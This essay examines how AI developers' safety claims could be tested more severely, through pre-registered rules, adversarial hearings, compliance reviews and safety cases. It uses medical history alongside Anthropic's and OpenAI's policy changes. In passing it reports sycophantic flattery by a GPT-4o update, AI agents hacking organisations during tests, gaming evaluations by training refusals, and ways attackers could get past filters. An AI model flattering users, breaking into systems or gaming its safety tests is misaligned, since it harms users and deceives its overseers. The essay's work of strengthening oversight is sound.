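Selective reporting can also make a hard test easy to pass. Mayo discusses an experiment in which the statistician Ronald Fisher tested a colleague who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. Someone who is only guessing has about a 4% chance of getting at least 12 of 16 cups right. If the guesser repeats the session 20 times and reports only the best one, the chance rises to 54%. Researchers can prevent this by announcing in advance which tests will count, if they stick to what they announced.

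Mayo describes a medical case in which patients depended on an easy test. Between 2007 and 2010, more than 100 people with cancer joined trials at Duke University because a statistical model was supposed to predict which chemotherapy would suit them. Its developers, Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins, strongly believed in it. The usual check on such a model is to hold back some of the data and see whether the model predicts it correctly. But this model could hardly fail the check because, as a student had warned, the team kept only the samples that fitted it best and removed more than half of the originals.

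Two researchers at another cancer centre, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, kept the two sets of data separate and found that the model did no better than chance. Potti replied that they had not used his method. Medical journals were reluctant to publish the criticism, which eventually appeared in a statistics journal. According to Mayo, the trials shut down only when it came out that Potti had exaggerated the honours on his CV. The model had already failed a severe test run by outsiders, but this was not enough to protect the patients.

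Mayo uses an everyday example to show how several imperfect tests can together make a severe one. She weighs herself on three scales before and after a trip to Britain, and all three show a gain of at least four pounds. Each scale might be faulty, but when she weighed herself holding three one-pound books, every scale registered the extra three pounds. It would be a preposterous coincidence if scales that weighed the books correctly all erred in the same direction when weighing her. An AI developer can do something similar by planting a flaw in a model before giving it to testers. If the testers miss that flaw, their failure to find others is only weak evidence that there are none.

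Many Bayesian statisticians instead measure evidence with the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. This is the same kind of likelihood ratio used earlier to measure the value of staff confidence. Mayo (2025) objects that the ratio is unaffected by aspects of a study's procedure that change how often its results mislead, such as whether researchers kept collecting data until they liked the result. Her critics accept that the ratio is unaffected but do not consider this a defect.

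Whichever side of this disagreement is right, someone reading a system card needs to know about the tests that the developer ran and left out. A Bayesian who knew that the developer had reported the best of 20 sessions would ask how likely the best of 20 was to look that good, and would also be unimpressed. Severity doesn't give the probability that a claim is true. Mayo accepts this, and distinguishes a poorly tested claim from an improbable one. People deciding on a release need to consider both how well a safety claim has been tested and how probable it is, because even a well-tested claim may be doubtful if most systems of that kind are dangerous.

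### Does science need stubborn people?

Merton's critics have objected that real scientists neither follow his norms nor ought to. Over about three and a half years, Ian Mitroff repeatedly interviewed 42 scientists who studied the Apollo moon rocks. *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974) reports that they considered the idea of the emotionally detached scientist naive, and that they rated some of the colleagues most committed to their own hypotheses among the most outstanding. Mitroff concluded that science has a counter-norm for each of Merton's norms. Under these counter-norms, scientists keep new findings secret until they can claim priority, judge results by the reputation of whoever produced them, compete for funding, and invest their careers in promoting their own theories.

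Popper can easily accept the finding about commitment, since he expected scientists to be partisans. The secrecy and the deference to reputation are harder for him to accept, because they weaken the criticism that is supposed to correct the partisans. But the moon scientists kept their findings secret only for a while, because they had to publish a result to get credit for it, and rivals in other laboratories had their own moon rocks to analyse. A company, by contrast, can make money from a model without publishing the evidence that it is safe.

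Thomas Kuhn defended commitment more directly in *The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research* (1963). He argued that scientists who abandoned a theory at the first failed prediction would never find out what it could do. A firm commitment gives them precise expectations and a reason to work on difficult details, so they notice when something really is wrong. Kuhn therefore thought that scientists' resistance to new ideas helps bring about the discoveries that eventually overthrow the old ones.

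Astronomy shows both the benefit and the risk of holding on to a theory when observations don't fit it. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers trusted Newton's theory, inferred that another planet was pulling on it, and found Neptune in 1846. They tried the same solution when Mercury's orbit also failed to match the theory, and spent decades looking for a planet called Vulcan, which doesn't exist. Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 with a new theory of gravity. The astronomers' mistake did little harm because nobody's safety depended on the answer. If an AI developer explains away a warning sign for that long, the public may be harmed.

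Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) uses mathematical models to show how stubbornness can help a group. Simulated researchers choose repeatedly between two options, such as two medical treatments. They see one another's results, update their beliefs and pick whichever option now looks better. If the better option does badly at first by chance, they may all give up on it.

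Suppose a new treatment works for 60% of patients and the old one for 50%. A first trial with ten patients has about a 17% chance of producing fewer than five successes. If every doctor sees that result and returns to the old treatment, nobody collects more data on the new one, and the mistake becomes permanent. If one stubborn doctor continues the trial until it includes 100 patients, the chance that fewer than half of the 100 do well is only about 4%, even with the bad start included.

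In Zollman's simulations, groups settled on the better option more often if their members had strong initial opinions, or if they saw only some of their colleagues' results. Groups with both features took too long to settle. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), by Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, later found that seeing fewer of their colleagues' results helped groups only when the problem was hard, for instance when the two options were nearly equal or there was little data.

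Zollman's real-life example is research on the cause of stomach ulcers. In 1954 Eddy Palmer looked for bacteria in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients and found none, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria were responsible. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that they were. Despite its size, Palmer's study was not a severe test, because he had apparently used a stain that showed the bacteria poorly. Medicine would have benefited if a few more researchers had refused to believe his result.

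A developer cannot justify its own confidence just by citing these models. Zollman's stubborn researchers hold different opinions and share their results, so anyone who is wrong eventually produces data that lets the others see the error. But a company tends to recruit people who think its project is worth doing, and it can keep their results to itself. In the models, stubborn researchers are useful when they keep investigating an option that everyone else has dismissed. Their equivalent at an AI company might be someone who keeps testing for a danger after colleagues have agreed it isn't there.

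### Could an AI company meet Longino's conditions?

If partisans can produce knowledge when others criticise them effectively, we need to know what makes criticism effective. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), the philosopher Helen Longino proposed four conditions for scientific communities. Rolin (2021) lists them as publicly recognised venues, uptake of criticism, shared standards, and tempered equality of intellectual authority. Anthropic is a good company to test against these conditions because it publishes so much. A company that published less would probably do worse.

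*Venues* are places where critics can publish objections and expect readers to take them as seriously as original research. METR's published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come close, but critics need the company's permission to see confidential evidence. In open science, anyone who doubts a result can try to refute it, and the best objection may come from a stranger the researchers would never have thought to ask. Outsiders can test a public model's behaviour without an invitation, but they can't check what happens during training or whether the filters on contractors' chats are on.

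*Uptake* means that people respond to criticism and change their views when the criticism is good. Longino expects this of critics as well. METR showed some uptake when it dropped its complaint about the miscounted survey because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording. Anthropic's record is harder to judge. It raised its description of the risk from automated research from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August, but its models had improved by then, so it might have made the change without any criticism. It could demonstrate uptake by publishing each objection with its answer and saying what it had changed as a result.

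*Shared standards* let the two sides use the same criteria to decide whether an objection succeeds. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing capability thresholds that outsiders can use to criticise it. But the company also writes the thresholds and can replace them, as it did with the one for AI research. In most sciences, no laboratory can change the standard of proof while others are checking its result.

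Setting a standard of evidence also means deciding which errors are worse. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, points out that researchers constantly trade false alarms against missed effects according to how bad they think each error would be. Anyone who relies on their results is trusting them to share the same values. A false alarm delays a developer's release, but if the developer misses a danger, much of the harm falls on other people. Even an honest and competent developer might therefore accept a weaker test than the public would choose.

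*Tempered equality of intellectual authority* means that an argument shouldn't win because its author is rich or powerful. "Tempered" allows for expertise, so a virologist's opinion on viruses can still count for more than a lawyer's. An AI company falls furthest short here. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's own risk assessment is adequate. An employee who disagrees is arguing with the boss, and an outside reviewer may depend on the company for access. Scientists also have bosses, but a laboratory director has no authority over the rest of the field.

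Secrecy underlies most of these difficulties. Merton called it the antithesis of the norm that scientists should share their findings. AI companies have some good reasons for it, since a full account of how a model could help make a biological weapon might help someone make one. They therefore cannot adopt Merton's remedy of complete openness for every safety claim. The alternative is to show the evidence to a smaller group, and who is in that group then matters a great deal.

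### Critics who only obstruct

Some critics are not trying to find the truth, and a system that rewards criticism may reward them too. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway documented how opponents of limits on fossil fuels used the complexity of the evidence to spread public doubt about climate change. Climate scientists could satisfy every condition for open debate and still lose years answering objections they had already answered.

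In *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (2015), Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed criteria for identifying harmful dissent. On their account, dissent is harmful if it meets four conditions: it violates the accepted standards of the field, wrongly rejecting the hypothesis it attacks would have severe consequences, the dissenters are protecting producers from risk at the public's expense, and the risks to producers and to the public fall largely on different people. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann replied in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that such criteria do not reliably separate bad dissent from good, and that attempts to police dissent may discourage useful critics.

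Longino's account has a related problem. If diverse perspectives improve criticism, her account seems to require science to cultivate racist and sexist scientists. Her defenders usually answer that such people don't respond to criticism, so her condition of uptake excludes them. In *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, Hicks considers this answer inadequate and argues that odious moral views are enough to justify marginalising someone.

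Whatever the right answer is for science, a developer should not be the one to apply it to its own critics. Most people who think an AI company is taking unacceptable risks are acting in good faith, but they may keep repeating an objection the company believes it has answered. The company could then sincerely describe them as unresponsive, or say they don't share its values. Biddle and Leuschner's criteria also apply to companies. A developer that uses tests that don't meet accepted standards to cast doubt on evidence of danger may be protecting its release schedule while the public bears the risk.

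### A court for disputed drugs

*Institutionalizing Dissent* (Biddle, 2013) proposes a way to guarantee serious opposition in pharmaceutical research. Drug companies carry out or pay for much of the research on their own products, and Biddle thought this left too little organised scepticism. He suggested that a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should hold adversarial hearings on controversial drugs, including ones already on sale. One group of experts would argue for the drug and another against it, before a panel of judges. He didn't ask the companies' scientists to become more sceptical. He based the idea for the hearings on the "science court" that the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz advocated in the 1960s and 1970s for settling disputed questions of fact.

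The history of the painkiller Vioxx, which Biddle had studied, shows what an official opponent might contribute. In 2000, Merck published a trial of about 8,000 patients in which 0.4% of those taking Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen protected the heart. But the trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether naproxen was protective or Vioxx was dangerous. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after a trial with a placebo group found that patients taking the drug had a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes.

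Merck's scientists may well have believed their explanation. An opposing team would have had a reason to look for another, and could have asked the judges to demand a placebo comparison while the drug was still new. Its members would not have needed to doubt Vioxx themselves, since their job would have been to build the best case against it. Such a hearing is the fullest form of institutional scepticism, because critics have a venue and the judges, who must reach a decision, can't ignore them. The company no longer sets the standard of proof, and the panel gives no weight to its seniority.

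Such hearings would have problems. People who know a drug well enough to judge it have often worked for its maker. Advocates want to win, so the opposing team may exaggerate weak objections. The judges are there to throw out bad objections, so much depends on who they are. Giving each side equal time can also make a one-sided question look balanced, and delay harms patients if the drug is good. Biddle's restriction to controversial drugs limits the damage, though somebody must decide which drugs count as controversial.

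Such a hearing is worth holding partly because the FDA can require a company to hand over trial data, keep legitimate trade secrets confidential, and refuse to approve the drug. A company could voluntarily set up a similar contest by paying one team to attack a safety claim and asking outsiders to judge the argument, but it would still choose the judges and decide whether to obey them.

Even so, a voluntary contest could have improved the evidence on Opus 4.6, because an opposing team would have had a strong reason to question the eleven staff members whose reassuring survey answers Anthropic did not follow up on.

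## Do rules set in advance hold when staff are confident?

A rule set in advance is easier to adopt than a formal contest. Before it has any results, a company decides what would count as bad news and what it will do about it. Suppose a developer claims that its next model can't help a beginner make a dangerous virus. While the model is still in training, the company publishes its plan for a test in which beginners attempt harmless laboratory tasks, some with the model's help and some without. It sets a threshold, such as the helped group finishing 20% more tasks, and promises not to release a model that crosses it until new safeguards have passed a test of their own. If the result is bad, some staff will be certain that it is a fluke, but the rule applies however certain they are. If the company releases the model anyway, outsiders who can see the result will know that it broke its promise.

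A company can get around its own safety rule unless it sets the test, the threshold and the consequence of crossing it in advance. If it hasn't named the test, it can pick an easy one. If it hasn't named the threshold, it can look at the score and then set the threshold a little higher. If it hasn't said what happens when a model crosses the threshold, it can admit that the model crossed it and release the model anyway. Honest staff can do this too, because an exception looks harmless to someone who is sure the model is safe. A rule that staff can set aside when they are confident therefore doesn't protect against mistaken confidence.

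### Heart trials before and after registration

Medical researchers have tried something similar. A drug trial produces many measurements, and researchers who pick the most favourable one afterwards gain the same unfair advantage as a guesser who reports only the best of 20 tea-tasting sessions. A US law of 1997 created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers name their main outcome in advance so that readers can tell whether they later changed it.

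Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease from before and after researchers began to register their trials. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency, funded all 55.

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
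| Number of trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No clear effect | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |

In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a statistically significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, they might have reported success about half the time, close to the earlier rate.

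Kaplan and Irvin looked for other explanations for the drop. The later trials did not face tougher comparisons, since about 60% of trials in both periods compared the treatment with a placebo. Unpublished failures probably don't explain the difference either, because almost all trials of this size get published. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and NHLBI was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. All of the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so the effect of registration can't be separated from the effects of other changes around 2000. They therefore did not claim that registration caused the drop.

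Their list of trials suggests that the choice of outcome also mattered. Ten of the 17 early successes were on intermediate measures such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, while only four of the 25 later trials used a main outcome of that kind. It is easier to lower someone's blood pressure than to prevent a death. But this can't fully explain the difference, because among trials that counted events such as heart attacks, strokes or deaths, about half of the early ones found a benefit, compared with one of the 21 later ones.

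Psychologists have a stricter version of the rule, called a registered report, in which a journal decides whether to publish a study by reviewing its plan before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

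Researchers chose which format to use, and some may have picked registered reports for risky ideas or for repeating findings they doubted. But that can't easily explain the 96%, because psychologists who plan a study carefully usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. At that rate, about a fifth of the studies in the ordinary papers should have failed to support their hypotheses, even if every hypothesis had been true. Scheel and colleagues thought it plausible that registered reports had reduced selective publication, false positives or both.

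The two comparisons are good evidence that sincere experts report far fewer successes when they have to commit in advance. They are weaker evidence about what commitment would do for AI safety, because a heart researcher usually hopes to find an effect, whereas a developer testing for danger hopes to find nothing. Registration stops people from finding effects by looking in many places, but a developer could still register a test that would miss a danger because it is too small or too easy. The developer would also have to state beforehand how large a danger its test could detect, and how reliably.

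A rule set in advance would also have to measure the right thing. Doctors used to give many heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, on the reasonable assumption that this would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, published in 1991, counted cardiac deaths and arrests instead. Patients on the drugs had more of them, making this the only early trial in the table that found harm. A rule based on heartbeats would have approved the drugs, no matter how faithfully the researchers followed it.

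### How a threshold gives way

Anthropic's first safety framework, from September 2023, came fairly close to a binding rule. It consisted of what Anthropic calls if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a given level of ability, the company would introduce stricter safeguards. The framework named tests in advance, and Anthropic committed to pausing if the safeguards weren't ready in time. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute.

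Anthropic's first change, in October 2024, was to replace the prespecified tests with a duty to make an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough below each threshold. It explained that predefined tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Both points are fair, and a company would learn little from an outdated test. But Anthropic could now choose its evidence after seeing how the model performed, and the heart trials suggest that this freedom can make a large difference.

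A threshold can also be too vague for anyone to tell whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that its preset levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. That month it adopted a new threshold for AI research, which a model would cross by compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers couldn't tell whether this meant twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers, and in April the company specified progress. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but progress stayed level because other sources of progress were slowing down. It explained that the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway acceleration, and said that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

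The threshold for new biological and chemical weapons changed too. In February it covered models that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team of experts. Since May it has covered models that can do the work of the few hundred specialists whose scarcity is now the main obstacle. Anthropic said the new wording better tracked the danger it was concerned about. That may be true, and the wording is more precise, but the threshold also seems harder to meet, because a model could help such a team a great deal without being able to replace a leading specialist.

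Models can also outgrow the tests. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer use those tests to argue strongly that the risk is low. It supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but that result was also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. The company put the biology safeguards in place as a precaution, without waiting for proof, but for AI research it relied on staff judgement, including the survey of 16 employees. If a threshold doesn't specify what to do when a result is unclear, the company can choose either response, and confident staff will tend to choose the less burdensome one.

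Finally, a company can rewrite a rule when it is about to apply. Anthropic first switched on its stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, in May 2025. On 14 May it narrowed the security part of that standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the danger came mainly from large numbers of outsiders getting past the safeguards. People outside the company can't tell whether it changed the standard because it found a flaw or because the standard would be hard to meet. Anthropic could have avoided this suspicion by applying the change only to later models.

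### The pledge to pause

Anthropic made its largest change on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its framework dropped language describing the framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The company now lists the measures it will take whatever its competitors do, and separately lists what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry list includes much of what Anthropic had promised to do alone, such as security strong enough to stop most governments from stealing a model.

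Anthropic's main stated reason was that the danger to the public depends on every developer. If one careful company stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also cited the ambiguity of its tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and later safeguards it might be unable to build alone. The research organisation RAND had called the highest level of security "currently not possible" in a report.

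Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in a personal post that the change would upset people who had thought of the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. The exception in the 2023 version covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version extended it to any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund observe that this was in a footnote, and that Anthropic did not correct the many people who took the pledge to be firmer than it was.

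They opposed the change at first but came to support it, mostly because they thought an honest conditional policy was better than a promise Anthropic would not keep. They also valued the new risk reports and noted that Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguard. But they still thought that dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse. They would have liked more promises that didn't depend on competitors, such as minimum spending on safety or board approval for the most capable models.

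The company also argues that if crossing a threshold forces a developer to stop, the developer has a strong reason to find that it hasn't crossed. Without that penalty, it may be more candid. Anthropic's declaration in November 2026 that it had met its AI research threshold gives this argument some support. But the declaration was much less useful than it would have been under the old policy, because it no longer obliged the company to stop.

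Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if it has strong evidence that all of them can show that their own risks are contained. Neither condition is met as long as several companies are close together and at least one is careless, and Anthropic itself judges whether either is met. For anyone worried about sincere mistakes, the main loss is the old pledge, which came closer than any other part of the policy to attaching a consequence to a bad result without first letting the company decide whether the consequence was worth it.

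Anthropic has replaced some of its old promises with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it grades itself on. One goal, recorded in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), was to build a system that could find ways past its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for doing so. The company set the goal in February with a deadline of 1 January 2027 and reported meeting it on 6 October. The goal has some of the virtues of a registered trial, because Anthropic named the comparison and the date beforehand. But Anthropic also judged whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the outsiders', and would have suffered only embarrassment if they weren't.

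A company can stop without a rule. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The pause and the delay may be more valuable than anything the old pledge would have produced, but Amodei presented them as voluntary, so the company can end them when it likes. They also came from people who were already worried, whereas a rule is for occasions when nobody at the company is worried but somebody should be.

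### What rules miss

Critics of rules have a serious case, and some of the best evidence for it comes from Anthropic. Its first policy required a full round of tests every three months, which Anthropic found led teams to focus on testing often rather than testing thoroughly or improving their methods. Making a model's sale depend on a test score also gives staff a reason to lower the score, and some ways of doing that, such as training the model to refuse the test questions, don't reduce the danger.

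Rules also cover only the dangers they list. Version 3.0 removed references to cyberattacks, which the old policy had listed only as an area under assessment. Williams and Freund guessed that Anthropic had come to think such attacks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. None of this was a catastrophe, so the company may have been right to drop the category. But a reader who relied on the policy to learn what might go wrong that summer would not have found hacking in it.

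The clearest case of a bad release that passed its tests is an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it frankly. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

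Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update had looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, whose job was to talk to each new model at length, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and did not name sycophancy. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The company released the update on the basis of the good results, despite the testers' unease.

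The user trial was a worse test than it looked because it measured the model partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had also trained the model partly on those ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in such a trial because of that fault, so the good result was not evidence against sycophancy. Adding more users or raising the pass mark would not have fixed this problem.

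This is a single case, known because it went badly, so it is weak evidence that experienced people's instincts should overrule tests. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and in its account it does not say how often testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine. If they felt uneasy about most updates, their unease about this one was weak evidence of a problem. Still, staff doubts are generally much better evidence than staff confidence, and here the company could have investigated for a week without losing much.

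OpenAI's remedy was another rule, a promise to treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a release even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the metrics are good. This suggests a way to combine rules with judgement, in which staff can hold back a model that passes a fixed test but cannot release one that fails, however confident they are. Such a policy would delay some harmless models, but a company could shorten the delays by asking doubters to say within a few days what they would want to test, and then running the test.

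### What a compliance review can establish

Even a well-designed rule does little if nobody can tell whether the company is following it. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* proposes that an independent outsider check. Such a review could make the company more careful and give its board and the public some assurance. It would also cost money, expose sensitive information to more people, and embarrass the company if it went badly. Much depends on choices the proposal leaves open, including what the reviewer may see, how much of the result becomes public, and whether a bad finding should affect a release.

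A reviewer of this kind might compare test dates with the schedule, read the minutes to see who approved a decision, and check that the safeguards described in a risk report are running. The last check might have caught the missing filters on contractors' chats, but the annual review Anthropic has promised covers only procedure and might not include that check.

Suppose Anthropic's experts badly underestimate how dangerous a model is, but their risk report goes through all the usual stages on time. A compliance reviewer could truthfully report that the company had followed every step. Many of the policy's duties begin only once the company "determines" or "concludes" that a model is dangerous, so a company that wrongly concludes that its model is not dangerous has fewer duties to break. Its compliance record may look better than that of a company that recognised the danger and then struggled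 to meet the stricter requirements.

A review would reveal more if the reviewer also applied the rules that the company recently abandoned. Anthropic makes this possible by publishing its old policies and a log of the changes. In February 2026 it removed the threshold for entry-level research, two weeks after admitting that it was getting hard to rule out that a model had crossed that threshold. A reviewer who checked only the policy in force at the end of the month would have had no reason to ask whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed it.

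## How much evidence should a developer have to show, and in what form?

A rule that requires evidence from a developer must specify how strong that evidence has to be. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model with dangerous abilities. A confident team and a worried team could disagree about whether the same safeguards meet that standard.

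### The cost of being wrong

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that how much evidence a claim needs depends on what happens if it is false. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is good enough. Rudner thought we should want much better evidence to accept that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

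Suppose that releasing a model is worth one unit to society, that a disaster would do 10,000 units of harm, and that the only alternative is never to release it, which is worth nothing. If the probability of disaster is *p*, release is worth 1 − 10,000*p* on average, which is positive only when *p* is below 1 in 10,000. At 1 in 5,000, the expected harm is two units, twice the benefit. The developer should then withhold the model even though it is 99.98% likely to cause no disaster.

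Few kinds of evidence are strong enough to bring a 10% risk down to 1 in 10,000, which requires a likelihood ratio of about 1,100. Staff confidence in the earlier invented example had a ratio of 1.36. A test that safe models always pass and dangerous ones pass 5% of the time has a ratio of 20, so the developer's model would have to pass three such tests with unrelated weaknesses. Establishing so small a probability from experience alone would take an enormous number of trials without an accident.

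The ratio of a disaster's cost to a release's value could be far from 10,000 to 1. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If a disaster cost $500 billion, the break-even probability would be 1 in 10,000 for a release worth $50 million and 1 in 100 for a release worth $5 billion.

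The risk at which a release breaks even can be very different for the company and for society. If the company would go bankrupt after paying $50 billion of the damage, a release worth $5 billion would break even for it at a risk of 1 in 10, ten times the risk that makes sense for society.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to others. An AI evaluator could likewise report a risk of 1 in 2,000 and let a regulator decide whether to allow the release. Rudner had anticipated this reply and answered that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted that the evidence supports that figure.

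Heather Douglas strengthened his side of the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) with a study of rats that had eaten dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Between 1978 and 1990, different pathologists examined slides of the same rats' livers and counted different numbers of tumours. Calling all the borderline slides malignant would tend to overstate the danger, and calling them all benign would tend to understate it. The pathologists therefore had to choose which error to risk before anyone could calculate a probability.

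Some results in AI evaluations are borderline, such as a laboratory plan in which the model got all but one step right. Evaluators can handle these fairly simply by reporting how many there were and how the overall result would change if they counted as successes.

### Who has to prove it?

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. In September 1960 a drug company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, could not show that it was dangerous, but she thought the evidence for its safety was poor and kept asking for more. Late in 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed an estimated 10,000 babies worldwide, few of them American. If Kelsey had needed to prove that thalidomide was dangerous, it would probably have been on sale in the United States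 within months.

US law on industrial chemicals put the burden of proof on the regulator. The Environmental Protection Agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos and issued it in 1989. Two years later a court overturned most of it, partly because the agency had not done enough to show that milder measures would fail.

OpenAI accepts in principle that developers should bear the burden of proof. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards before their models pass each set capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as opposing fully autonomous self-improvement by AI "unless and until it can be done safely". But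 Altman and Brockman left open how anyone would enforce the thresholds. Kelsey's doubts, by contrast, mattered because the drug company couldn't sell its product until she was satisfied.

Asking for more evidence also has drawbacks. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to deploy. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer, to gather "more evidence of alignment before proceeding". Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes substantial engineering work, significant costs and delays to research. OpenAI also estimated that its expanded monitoring added 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity.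 It gave safety research priority in the move to more secure systems, which suggests that the new requirements had delayed some of that research too.

The break-even example can show when extra evidence is worth a delay. Suppose the risk is 1 in 5,000 and a further test would delay the release enough to lose 5% of its value. The test catches 80% of dangerous models and never fails a safe one. If the model passes, the risk falls to about 1 in 25,000, and releasing it is worth about 0.55 units on average, even with the delay. Releasing it untested would lose one unit on average.

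If the initial risk had been one in a million, the same test would have prevented 0.008 units of expected loss at a cost of 0.05 units, so it would not have been worth running. A developer that is sure of its model will tend to think the risk is already that low. Outsiders therefore need an independent reason to agree before they let it skip the test.

### A small safety case

A developer with enough evidence still has to arrange it so that critics can find the weak points. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation use safety cases for this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The case has to specify the context because a model that is safe behind filters may not be safe without them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to decisions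 about developing a system as well as deploying it.

A safety case has a main claim, smaller claims meant to together establish it, and evidence for each. A defeater is a specific reason one of these steps may fail. For example, a developer's main claim might be that strangers can't get enough help from its model to make a dangerous virus.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Every request passes through the filters | The engineers' description of the system | Some users may reach the model by a route without filters |
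| The filters block 99% of dangerous requests | A test with 2,000 dangerous requests | Attackers may word their requests differently from the testers |
| People who keep trying lose their accounts | A rule that closes an account after 20 blocked requests | Attackers may open new accounts |

The developer argues that making a virus would take about 50 dangerous answers, and that attackers would lose their accounts long before getting them. If one dangerous request in 100 gets through and an account is closed at its twentieth blocked request, an attacker has an 18% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer from each account. Collecting all 50 would take about 250 accounts on average.

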